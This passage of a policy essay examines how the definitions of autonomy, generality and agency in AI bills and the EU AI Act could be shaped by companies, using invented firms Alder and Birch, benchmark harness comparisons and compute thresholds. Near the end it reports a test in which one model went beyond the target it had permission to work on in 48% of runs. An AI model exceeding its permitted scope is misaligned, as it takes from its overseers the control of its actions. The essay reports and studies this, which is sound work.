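**The assistant with approval** has strong generality and intelligence. Its approval prompts are a form of human oversight, so as sold it lacks strong autonomy and belongs in Aguirre's tier 2. But a user can turn the prompts off, so it "can easily be made to" act alone, which suggests tier 3. Even if the company removed that setting, the assistant might still fall in tier 3, because the company could restore unattended operation with a small software update. Aguirre's definition does not specify whose changes count.

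Approval, Alder's favourite feature, makes no difference under either bill as drafted. The duties in S. 2938 depend on training compute, and the Sanders–Casar ban depends on what a system has the capacity to do. To benefit from the feature, Alder would have to persuade Congress to add an exemption.

**The assistant without approval** has all three of Aguirre's properties and stays below his compute cap, so it could be sold once it met the tier 3 conditions. It meets the first condition for superintelligence in S. 2938 and arguably the second, but not the third unless it can alter its own functions. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, it would count as superintelligence by the word "match" but probably not by the word "exceed". The precursor clause would probably cover it either way, along with the version with approval, because an assistant that programs as well as a professional could plausibly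 "greatly accelerate" AI research.

**The bundle** is the hardest to classify. Each specialist is strong only in intelligence, which puts it in tier 1. The bundle as a whole also has strong autonomy and a wide scope, but strong generality in Aguirre's sense also requires performing untrained tasks and learning new ones, which this bundle might not do. That suggests tier 2. However, the main essay describes composite systems like this one as "highly general" when taken as a whole, which would put the bundle in tier 3.

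The bills have the same problem. Training each specialist took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below both American thresholds, but training all of them took 1.6 × 10²⁶, above both. S. 2938 defines an AI system as "a particular model, program, or tool". A bundle sold as one product seems to be a program, but the threshold applies to a system that "was trained", and the company trained the models separately.

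**The open-weight model** is sold without the ability to act on its own, but a programmer could add scaffolding to turn it into an agent. It therefore seems easy to make autonomous, which would put it in Aguirre's tier 3. However, he lists GPT-4 as lacking autonomy, even though programmers could attach tools to it too. If that example takes priority over the general wording, the open-weight model is in tier 2.

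Tier 3 would amount to a ban on the open-weight model, because it requires a kill switch that nobody can remove, and anyone who holds a model's weights can delete the software around them. A company that runs its model only on its own servers could at least try to comply. S. 2938 would impose duties on the rival assistant but not on the open-weight model, which is below its threshold. The Sanders–Casar pause would apply to the open-weight model, and if the model has a precursor trait, the word "possess" would extend the ban to everyone who has downloaded a copy.

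**The protein designer** is the closest of these products to pure tool AI. Aguirre's example of AlphaFold puts it in tier 1, S. 2938 would not affect it, and it is too small for the Sanders–Casar pause. But a program that can design a medicine may also be able to design a toxin, and the Sanders–Casar bill counts the capacity to "uplift" biological weapons as a precursor. The bill could permanently ban a narrow program for one ability, even though Roll Call reports that Casar is excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The draft treaty's numerical limit alone would also rule out the protein designer's training run.

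Which products each definition would permit or ban depends more on a few choices of wording than on how dangerous its drafters think AI is, and a company could try to influence each of those choices.

### "And", "or" and the extra condition

Three properties can be present or absent in eight combinations. A definition that joins them with "and" covers only the combination with all three, while one that joins them with "or" covers the seven with at least one, so nearly every developer of capable models would prefer "and". The six Sanders–Casar precursors make 64 combinations, and the bill would permit only the one with no precursors.

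But Alder gains nothing over Birch if both companies' products escape the ban. It needs a condition that Birch's product meets and its own doesn't, such as "and acts without approval of each step". When a definition requires a system to meet every condition, each added condition narrows the ban, even one that sounds strict. A lobbyist could present the self-modification clause in S. 2938 as an extra safeguard, even though it exempts every system that can't modify itself.

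The next American argument may be about the "or" in the existing bill's clause on systems that "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Casar's "skinny bill" would target recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Reason points out that the existing bill uses that term once and never defines it. When asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, where the clause on AI research is the nearest equivalent. Reason's argument that the existing bill would outlaw current models relies largely on this clause, because the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. Lawyers could dispute at length whether that counts as "greatly"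 accelerating research.

A laboratory that keeps people in charge of its research would want to delete "or greatly accelerate" and insert "fully" before "automate". Those changes would make its present models legal and limit the ban to companies that went further. Some people with no product to protect might also welcome a narrower bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for acting but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary, though he did not propose this wording.

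Graded consequences, like Aguirre's, would make such requests less valuable. If a product with two strong properties still needs registration and audits, a company that escapes the third has fewer obligations but is still regulated. But many more products would need paperwork, and regulators would have to make several difficult judgements about each product instead of one. Grading would also leave some systems on sale that a broad ban would have stopped.

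### How easy is "easily modified"?

Without the words "can easily be modified", a company could sell a dangerous system with one setting turned off. But S. 2938 does not define "easily" or specify who would do the modifying, so it is unclear which systems the phrase would cover.

Suppose an incumbent runs its model on its own servers and its main competitor publishes weights. The incumbent would want the phrase to read "easily modified by a user", because only the competitor's users can alter the model. The change has a good safety argument behind it, since a company that hosts its own model can monitor customers and withdraw the product. But it would ignore the incumbent's own ability to remove every restriction overnight. A publisher of open weights would prefer to count only changes that the developer makes or encourages, which would excuse it from nearly everything its users do.

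Legislators could replace "easily" with a budget. A system would count as autonomous if a competent team could make it so within, say, 200 hours and $50,000, no matter who employed the team. Testers would apply the same budget to closed and open models, and developers of closed models would give them access. This would make the outcome much more predictable, but the budget would go out of date as programming became cheaper. Every general model might count as a prohibited agent if the budget were generous, because adding tools takes so little work, while a small budget would permit systems that a determined criminal could make autonomous in a month.

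### The part, the whole and the purpose

A company with twenty specialist products would want the law to examine each model separately. It could then sell them together as one service that competes with a general assistant, while a young company with a single general model would have no comparable option. The company with specialist products could find a respectable argument in Aguirre's Keep the Future Human, which recommends composite systems because people can monitor the work that passes between the parts and because no single part would be close to AGI.

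The alternative is to treat whatever the customer buys as one system and add up the training compute of its parts. That would close the loophole, but an ordinary office suite with translation, search and a writing aid might then count as general. It would also remove a reason to build systems from separate parts that can be inspected, which may be safer. A compromise would be to judge the whole product but give credit for barriers between its parts that testers have tried and failed to get round, though few small companies could afford such thorough testing.

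Judging a product as a whole can also hurt an incumbent. Aguirre's second cap limits a model's speed in use, which he approximates as the total speed of the computers running it. Read literally, the cap could put a popular assistant in the prohibited tier because it has millions of customers, even if each gets the same modest service as a competitor's few thousand. Counting the computation behind each customer's task would avoid this, but a regulator might then miss many copies working together.

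The method of counting compute also affects companies that train their models on the output of other companies' models. Under Aguirre's accounting, a small model trained on a larger model's output inherits the larger one's training compute. If a start-up uses 10²⁴ operations to train a model on text from one that took 3 × 10²⁶, the law would treat the new model as slightly larger than the original. S. 2938 refers only to the computing power a developer used to train a system, and it is unclear whether that includes the larger model's share. Counting inherited compute stops developers from escaping a limit by moving abilities into a small model, but it also gives the owner of a large model a way to burden anyone who trains on its output. The owner's own small models would inherit the same compute if trained this way. One remedy is to count inherited compute only when the new model also passes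 a test of ability. This is fairer to developers of weak models, but it brings back the measurement problems that a compute count was supposed to avoid.

Companies have even more control over a definition based on intended use. Aguirre's "narrow" safe harbour depends on the tasks for which a developer specifically designed and trained the system, and "weak" depends on how well the system performs its intended tasks. The developer is the main source of evidence about both. Alder could easily make its system look narrow by describing a modest purpose, or weak by describing a very ambitious one that the system performs badly, such as running an entire company.

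The bills avoid this by looking at what a system can do, but that is why the protein designer risks a ban. A workable rule could start with the declared purpose and withdraw the exemption if tests find strong performance well outside it. The rule would work only if testers could measure that performance reliably, and they can't try every task. A useful product might lose its exemption over a harmless hidden ability while a harmful ability went unnoticed.

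### Named examples and products already on sale

Aguirre names products to help readers understand his categories. The same list in a statute would be worth a lot of money to a company whose product was listed as permitted. That company could reassure customers without hiring a lawyer, while a competitor with a similar product would have to argue that it was close enough to the listed one.

A product can also keep its name while its abilities change. Aguirre cites Siri as a system without strong intelligence, but Apple could release a far more capable model under the same name. Legislators could reduce the problem by naming dated versions or describing invented products with stated abilities, and by letting every example expire after two years. Invented examples would be harder for the public to picture. Less familiar examples would hurt small companies most, because they can't afford detailed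 legal advice and rely on the examples instead.

An exemption for products already on sale would protect incumbents more openly, but S. 2938 has none. It defines deployment to include selling a system or otherwise providing access to it, so a developer above the threshold would have to join the testing programme even if customers had used its product for years.

The Sanders–Casar pause could in effect exempt existing systems. Reports describe a pause on the development of advanced AI but do not make clear whether companies could keep selling systems they had already finished. If they could, a company already selling a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations would keep its customers, while a competitor halfway through training an equivalent would have to stop. The pause would end only once the new department's staff and rules were ready, so the department would decide how long this advantage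 lasted. The ban on precursors works against incumbents because it also covers possessing and deploying a system. An incumbent would therefore benefit most from a bill that kept the pause but dropped the ban on precursors.

According to Roll Call, Casar has said that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Their objection is to the pause itself, so it isn't evidence that a company is trying to keep its competitors paused.

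Legislators could let companies keep selling existing systems and developing unfinished ones on the same temporary terms, and require both kinds of system to pass the same tests by the same date. This would be fair, but it would allow more risky work in the meantime, which is a serious drawback if the danger is as great as the sponsors believe. Stopping both sales and development would be equally fair and safer, but customers would lose software they depend on.

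### The price of permission

Requiring permission to sell can favour large companies even when the definition is neutral. Aguirre's scheme requires a developer in tier 2 to have a safety case, independent audits and approval from national authorities wherever people can use the model. The Sanders–Casar bill would require companies to submit plans before development and obtain final approval before public release. The costs of meeting these requirements are largely fixed, so companies with few customers pay more per customer. The penalties can also favour large companies, because a minimum fine of $1 million a day would use up a start-up's $10 million in ten days.

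Waiting for approval may hurt a new company more than paying for it. An incumbent with approval can keep selling its current version while officials examine the next one, but a new company has nothing to sell until they finish. Vague terms add to the difficulty. Reason reports that the Sanders–Casar criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. A founder who can't tell whether a model has a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence might sensibly choose another business, while a large company could commission several legal opinions.

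Aguirre's compute safe harbour is a cheap alternative for small models, since developers only need to estimate their compute. For other products, the government could charge fees in proportion to revenue, publish successful safety cases as templates and set a deadline for each decision. Taxpayers or large companies would have to make up for the lower fees that small companies pay, and published safety cases might show attackers where a system is weak. If the government misses a deadline, treating that as approval is risky, while treating it as refusal does little to help the applicant.

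### Who may move the line

The three texts let different people change the definition. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition of an advanced AI system, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. A company that wanted to change the threshold quietly would have to persuade the department and then both houses of Congress. Correcting a mistake would be just as hard. Developers keep getting more ability from the same amount of computing, so a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations would gradually permit more capable systems.

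In Aguirre's example of a compute cap, an international agency could lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that proved safe. This would keep the line up to date and give companies a much smaller group of officials to persuade. His consortia could have even more influence, because changing the meaning of "passive" could move many products across the line without changing the number. A board of experts would advise the Sanders–Casar department. The open-ended phrase "could lead to" might also let officials or courts add a seventh precursor to the six.

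Letting officials tighten the rule quickly while requiring Congress to loosen it is a sensible precaution against dangerous AI, but it does not protect competitors. Alder gains if only Birch's product violates the tightened rule, so a company seeking to exclude a rival would press officials to tighten it.

A better protection against capture would treat changes in both directions alike. Officials could change the definition at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after a year unless Congress confirmed it. They would also have to publish every outside proposal for new wording, with the name of whoever sent it and a list of the products whose legal status it would change. A consortium would have to publish its drafts and give seats to customers and small developers, and officials would make the final decision. These rules would take time, discourage some engineers from speaking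 frankly, and leave investors unsure for a year whether a product would be permitted. They would also produce the records needed to find out whether an incumbent had asked for the wording.

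## Technical tests: can autonomy, generality and agency be measured?

An inspector who has to apply a word such as "autonomous" or "passive" needs a test that gives much the same result whoever runs it. If a product can legitimately score anywhere from 50 to 80 depending on how the tester sets up the exercise, and the legal threshold is 65, its maker and its competitors can each argue for whichever side of the threshold suits them. The looser the test, the more products fall into this disputed range. The maker of such a product may be able to lobby for a favorable test instead of a favorable definition, and far fewer people will be watching.

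### Autonomy as a design choice

The essay *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* ranks software agents on five levels by the role they leave to the user. This scale suits Alder and Birch, and the last column below applies it to an accounting assistant.

| Level | User's role | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | operator | reads an invoice or drafts an email when the clerk asks |
| 2 | collaborator | shares the batch with the clerk, who can take over any part |
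| 3 | consultant | plans and does the work, asking the clerk for advice along the way |
| 4 | approver | works alone unless it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential |
| 5 | observer | does everything, while the clerk can only read the log or switch it off |

The essay treats autonomy as a design choice the developer makes separately from the agent's capabilities. It describes one research agent at all five levels, with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report. At level 1 the agent suggests search terms while the user does the research. At level 5 it delivers the finished report with its own data analysis and charts. The essay describes these versions without testing them, but a competent programmer could build all five.

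Birch's assistant is at level 5. If Birch adds one prompt before each payment, the assistant drops to level 4, and if it also has to ask the clerk which suppliers to chase first, it drops to about level 3. Neither change alters the model, and Birch's engineers could reverse both in an afternoon.

Alder's product is hard to assign to a level. The clerk only approves actions, which sounds like level 4, but level 4 agents ask only about obstacles and consequential actions, while Alder's asks before all 40 steps. Like Alder's product, a level 1 agent never acts until the user agrees, but a level 1 user also does the planning. Alder's lawyers would argue for level 1 and Birch's for level 4, and both could quote the essay in support.

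The essay also proposes a way to measure an agent's level. A tester runs the agent on a set of tasks without human help. If it succeeds on a large enough share of them, it is at level 5. Otherwise, the tester adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it succeeds on enough tasks. Alder's assistant would stall at its first prompt but succeed once someone was there to approve its actions, so this test would put it at level 4.

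The autonomy rating depends heavily on the pass mark. If Birch's assistant handles 90% of batches correctly alone, a pass mark of 85% puts it at level 5, while a pass mark of 95% puts it at level 4 or lower. A company could therefore get a lower rating by asking for a higher pass mark, or even by selling a less reliable product.

Under the essay's scheme, an outside body would certify the highest level at which an agent may run, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after giving the agent a new tool. But the essay concedes that a level 4 agent that can earn money after a user's simple approval is about as risky as a level 5 agent that needs no approval. This weakens the case for any ban based only on whether an agent needs approval.

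### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Some researchers reject levels altogether. In *Mind the Gap*, Osmond and Jego (2026) compared eleven definitions and descriptions of agentic AI, which takes many steps toward a goal. Most came from regulators and other public bodies, one from an academic paper and one from a bank. They call it a fallacy to treat autonomy as a sliding scale. In their view, a system is an agent because of a loop in its scaffolding, the software around the model. This software prompts the model for the next step, treats the reply as a command, carries it out through an outside service, adds the result to the model's input and repeats until the job is done.

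A chat model that could only draft emails becomes something like Birch's product when it is given this loop and connected to a company's bank account. Removing the loop turns it back into a chat model. A law based on the loop would treat Alder and Birch alike, since both products have one, so it would be much more neutral between them than a law based on approval. Its drawback is that human checks would make no difference under it, even when they work.

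Several definitions in the survey would distinguish products by a feature that has little bearing on risk. The European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report both reserve "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents work together. Their definitions would exclude a single model that can change a live database, while New Zealand's guidance would include it. Osmond and Jego warn of a similar gap if regulators define agentic AI as "Level 4 or 5" on a scale where level 3 already covers single models that plan and carry out several steps. That definition would accidentally create a safe harbour for those products.

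Their criticism of levels goes too far, though, because autonomy can vary by degree. They describe it as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the action, and a company can require that confirmation for 40 steps, for ten or for one. Their proposed definition also refers to "minimal human intervention", which is a matter of degree.

Osmond and Jego assembled that definition from the documentation of Anthropic, Google Cloud, OpenAI, Microsoft, C3.ai and Meta. It describes an agentic system as one "operating within prescribed instructions and guardrails", so a careless company could argue that its product is not agentic because it has no guardrails. There is no sign that any of the six developers wanted this result. But Osmond and Jego blame bad definitions on the absence of engineers from the drafting, and they recommend close collaboration with the people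 who build these systems, many of whom work for incumbents.

### Generality: levels, percentages and different quantities

*Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., Google DeepMind, 2023) ranks general systems by how they compare with people across a wide range of non-physical tasks. An "emerging" AGI is equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, and the higher levels require the 90th percentile, the 99th percentile and better performance than any human. The paper places the leading chatbots of 2023 at "emerging". It does not settle which tasks to test, so if a law banned "competent AGI", someone else would have to choose them.

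*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) is more specific. It starts from a psychological theory of human intelligence and defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests ten broad abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and several kinds of memory, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 58%.

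The equal weights are a choice, so a percentage isn't necessarily more objective than a level. Neither model scored any points for storing long-term memories. If a committee dropped that ability from the list, GPT-5's 58 points out of 100 would become 58 out of 90, or 64%. If the law banned only systems that match an adult on all ten abilities, a company could legally sell one that matches an adult on nine but can't store long-term memories.

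Its customers could then attach a database that feeds old conversations back into the model, which is how most commercial "memory" works. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds only hide the missing ability, but an accountant whose assistant can retrieve last year's invoices might not notice the difference.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that more data will not reconcile these approaches, because they measure different quantities. It groups definitions by what they count as an achievement, such as performing tasks, replacing paid workers, matching a human profile of abilities or learning new skills efficiently. It then tests one claim against each group of definitions, that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

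Evidence from 2024 and 2025 supported the claim only under the definitions based on task performance, and not under DeepMind's levels, the psychological profile or the learning-efficiency approach. The economic definitions could not be applied without data on whether AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones chose and scored the definitions alone, so another reader might sort some of them differently. Whatever the scores, a committee that chooses what to measure has already decided a good deal about which products count as general.

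He also wants anyone adopting a definition to record who wrote it, who profits from it, who certifies the results and who may revise it. If the record shows that a company with a stake in the outcome is involved, officials have a reason to get someone else to check the results.

Verdicts can also go out of date within a year. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that tests how well a system picks up new rules. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

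### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of test setup

The newest version of that test shows how much a generality score can depend on who sets up the test. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a system into simple turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with the number a typical human needed. To get 100%, the system has to finish every level in no more actions than the typical human.

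ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of harness, or scaffolding around a model, that ARC Prize uses to run the test. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write. The "provider adapter" uses features designed by the model's own developer, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the record when it gets long.

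| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 81.2% | 97.7% (probably) |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal. The 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that doesn't label the harness. The table's figure for Gemini 4 Argon matches that model's adapter score, so the Claude figure is probably an adapter score too.

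The two harnesses rank the companies differently. A law that defined a general system as one that scores above 75% with the standard harness would ban Claude Fable 5.2 but neither version of Astra. A threshold of 99% with the adapter would do the reverse. A legislator could describe either law as a ban on systems that pass ARC-AGI-3.

There are reasonable arguments for both harnesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with the two features turned on. OpenAI recommended using these features when comparing models because they match how its customers use its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that standard settings keep comparisons fair. ARC Prize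 now publishes both results because it thinks the two harnesses measure different things.

OpenAI wanted the higher score in July because a high score helps sell the product. If a high score could get the product banned, OpenAI would have good reason to adopt ARC Prize's argument about fairness. The score also depends on the effort setting chosen. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at maximum effort and 17.5% at low effort.

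People outside the company that developed a model can also raise its score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe scaffolding that has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this scaffolding and 13% with the official harness, using the same weights. An inspector who had cleared the model as narrow based on its official score would have been wrong once this scaffolding appeared, even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

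Whether gains like these count may depend on whether the law covers models or systems. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed hundreds of papers and official documents and found the boundary between the two poorly defined. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters and architecture, and a system as the model plus everything else, including the interface that handles inputs and outputs. This distinction is clear enough for assigning legal duties, but it doesn't make the test score a measure of the model alone, because a model can't play a game without an interface.

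Companies already use this boundary to defend themselves. Sun and colleagues recount that when regulators objected to Clearview AI's facial recognition product, the company answered that its algorithm was a neutral component, separate from its database. Differences in privacy law affected where Clearview could keep operating more than this argument did.

A perfect score wouldn't settle whether a system is AGI either. ARC Prize does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

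### Agency: scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Agency is the most abstract of the three properties, and researchers have tried to define it mathematically. MacDermott, Fox, Belardinelli and Everitt (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that it makes sense to treat something as having goals if doing so helps to predict it. Their method has four main steps:

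1. Describe the situation as a set of variables, and mark which of them the system decides.
2. Pick a possible goal and express it as a score for each outcome.
3. For each level of success at that goal, work out the most random behaviour that would still achieve it. This gives a set of predictions that assume the goal and nothing else.
4. Find the prediction in that set that best fits what the system does, and measure how much better it is than guessing at random.

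For a system that makes one decision, the score is the average of

log₂ P(action, given the goal) − log₂ P(action, at random)

Suppose Birch's assistant must either pay or hold each invoice, and the goal being tested is to choose correctly. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the best prediction gives the correct action a probability of 0.9, while random guessing gives it 0.5. The score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. An assistant that was always right would score 1, and one that chose at random would score 0. If the goal is unknown, the tester repeats the calculation for many possible goals and keeps the highest score.

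The definition is exact, but the tester still makes choices that change the result. Scores add up over decisions, so an assistant that makes 40 small decisions can score far higher than one that makes a single large decision, even if they do the same job. The result also depends on the list of possible goals, because with a long enough list a tester can find a strange goal that fits almost any regular behaviour.

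*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general objection. It examines four properties that philosophers and biologists consider essential to agency: the system has a boundary with its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts. The paper argues that an observer can't judge any of the four without first making a choice that the facts don't settle, such as where to draw the boundary, and that any measurement of agency is therefore relative to a frame of reference.

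The accounting assistants show how this could matter in a dispute. Suppose Alder's software also gets 90% of invoices right, and its clerk notices and corrects half of the mistakes. If the tester draws the boundary around the software, Alder's product scores 0.53, the same as Birch's. If the tester draws it around everything that happens before money leaves the bank, the clerk is part of Alder's system, which is now right 95% of the time and scores 0.71. Birch could cite that higher score to a regulator, even though it was a human check that made Alder's system look more like an agent.

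Agency could still be useful in law. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and speed limits work well because everyone measures speed against the road. Legislators could likewise specify the boundary, the list of goals and the size of a decision. But someone would have to write that specification, and outsiders would find it harder to follow than an argument about approve buttons. MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure in a small simulated world, which is very different from the environment of a commercial assistant with internet access.

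### Compute: easy to check, easy to miss with

A test based on training compute avoids most of these arguments. Training a typical language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a piece of text) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens would therefore take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

An inspector can check the answer against the hardware. If 26,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run for 100 days at 40% of capacity, they also perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer knows the figure before training starts, and calculating it doesn't require agreement on what intelligence is. But the inspector needs the company's records, because outsiders can only estimate how many chips it used and for how long.

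But a count of operations doesn't account for better algorithms, so models under a fixed limit, such as the 10²⁶ operations in S. 2938, can become more capable over time. The count also excludes improvements made after training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95% with no increase in its training compute.

A compute limit also favours companies that train models more efficiently. If Alder can build a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and Birch needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ to build an equally capable one, a limit of 10²⁶ bans only Birch's. Alder would benefit without misreporting anything or asking for the limit. Companies can also plan a training run to stay just below a known limit.

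Defenders of compute thresholds accept that the exact number is arbitrary. The voting age is also arbitrary, and countries keep one because the alternative is to examine every citizen's judgment. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as a first filter to select models for closer examination. Officials can change the threshold as training methods improve.

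This is a good reply when the consequence is an examination, because a mistake only means some extra time and paperwork for the developer, but it is much weaker when the consequence is a ban. Updating the limit doesn't fully solve the problem, because developers differ in efficiency. A limit low enough to cover the most efficient company's dangerous model will also cover weaker models from other companies.

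### What a company could influence and what a score shows

Autonomy is probably the easiest property for a company to change, because it can add a prompt, remove a tool or switch off a loop without retraining the model, then undo the change after the inspection. To influence a generality result, the company has to persuade officials to use a particular set of tasks, harness and effort setting, though it can usually find a sincere expert who already prefers them. Formal measures of agency are at least as open to dispute, but none of the three draft texts relies on one. A company has little room to dispute a compute figure, so its best opportunities come earlier, when legislators choose the limit and when its own engineers plan the next model.

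Passing any of the performance tests shows that a system has an ability, but failing may mean either that it lacks the ability or that the tester used poor scaffolding. This weakness matters especially for a law that permits tools, because a company seeking an exemption as tool AI needs to show that its product *can't* do something. The company also has no reason to look hard for better scaffolding.

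A company's competitors have a reason to show that its product is general. A regulator could let anyone submit scaffolding for use in the official test and judge each product by its best result. This would make it much harder to pass off a general system as a narrow one. It would also let rivals harass a small company with repeated submissions, so the regulator would need a deadline and perhaps a fee for submissions that didn't change the result.

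Even an accurate score for autonomy, generality or agency is weak evidence of how a system will behave. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Astra is far more general than Sol as measured by ARC-AGI-3, so a ban based on that score would remove the better-behaved model and leave the other on sale.

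One test of one kind of misbehaviour doesn't prove that Astra is safer overall. It's also fair to care about generality, because a more capable system can do more damage on the rare occasion when it goes wrong. But a regulator checking whether Birch's assistant is more dangerous than Alder's would learn more from each assistant's rate of wrong payments, the largest sum it could lose before anyone noticed, and how it behaves when a task can't be done.

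## Documented disputes over definitions in AI law and contracts

AI companies have argued over legal definitions since at least 2021, and some of their requests are on record. Most of the companies wanted lighter rules for their own products. None of the requests described here is for a clause like Alder's, which would keep one product on sale and ban another that does the same job. However, some would have affected competitors unevenly.

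### What counts as an AI system in Europe

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act defined an AI system as software built with any technique on a list that included machine learning, logical rules and ordinary statistics. It placed the strictest duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending. A bank that scored loan applicants with an old statistical formula would therefore have had the same duties as one that used a neural network.

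Joanna Bryson, a professor at the Hertie School in Berlin, opposed efforts to narrow the definition. In a March 2022 article for Wired, she described a definition that a Google representative had proposed. She thought the law should cover automated decisions regardless of the technique that produced them.

The final Act, adopted in 2024, dropped the list of techniques and covers machine-based systems that operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. An explanatory passage excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people. This definition is narrower than the one in the 2021 proposal, but it still covers nearly everything people now call AI.

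According to Bryson, an incumbent, Google, did ask for different wording, but there is little sign that the change would have hurt its rivals. Google's main AI products use machine learning, which both the proposal and the final Act cover, so a narrower text would mostly have helped companies that sell simpler software. National governments also wanted a narrower definition, so even a close match between the final definition and Google's wording would be weak evidence of its influence.

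### General-purpose models: OpenAI, Mistral and Meta

The EU's 2021 AI Act proposal sorted AI by use and had no category for a model with thousands of uses. In 2022, legislators considered treating such models as high-risk. That September, OpenAI sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not a high-risk system in itself, though customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI also opposed an amendment that could have made a system high-risk for producing text or images that people might mistake for human work. TIME obtained OpenAI's response through freedom of information requests and reported on it in June 2023.

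Parliament's 2023 text largely gave OpenAI the change it had asked for. It left out the wording OpenAI opposed and gave makers of large models a separate, lighter set of duties. The change also helped every other company that made general models, including OpenAI's closest competitors, and TIME reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction. This was ordinary industry lobbying, and the burden fell mainly on customers. A hospital that built a triage tool on GPT-3 would still have had the duties for high-risk systems, with less help from the model's maker.

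In November 2023, when the EU's AI Act was nearly finished, France, Germany and Italy published a joint paper opposing binding rules for the models themselves. They proposed codes of conduct instead, with no penalties at first. Press reports attributed much of this resistance to two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said publicly that the law should regulate products and not the models underneath them. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was an adviser to Mistral. It is plausible that the start-ups changed their governments' positions, but this is an inference.

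The three governments got much less than they wanted. The Act gives makers of all general-purpose models some documentation and copyright duties. It adds testing, security and incident reporting duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The models Mistral had published by December 2023 were well below that threshold, while the largest American models were probably above it. Mistral therefore gained an advantage from a type of rule it had argued against, but would keep that advantage only while its models stayed below the threshold.

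In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument for protecting European companies had helped an American one. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show who was behind the French position.

The Act also exempts open-source models from some of the documentation duties, unless they have systemic risk. Meta had campaigned for lighter treatment of open models and calls its Llama models open source. But the Llama licence requires any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which affects few companies other than Meta's largest competitors. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains a widely used definition of the term, says Llama doesn't meet it. In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines that exclude licences with that kind of user limit from the exemption,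 so Llama doesn't qualify.

| Request | Wording adopted |
|---|---|
| Google representative, according to Bryson: a different definition of AI | no list of techniques; software that only follows human-written rules is excluded |
| OpenAI: general-purpose models should not be high-risk in themselves | not high-risk by default, but subject to separate duties |
| France, Germany and Italy: codes of conduct for models | binding duties for all, with more above 10²⁵ operations |
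| Meta: lighter rules for open models | partial exemption, which Llama's user limit fails |

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine their makers in August 2026.

### Size floors in American laws

American bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models, often combine a compute threshold with a minimum company size. The minimum exempts small companies, which an incumbent worried about start-ups would not want. But it can still favour some companies over others, depending on whether it measures revenue or spending.

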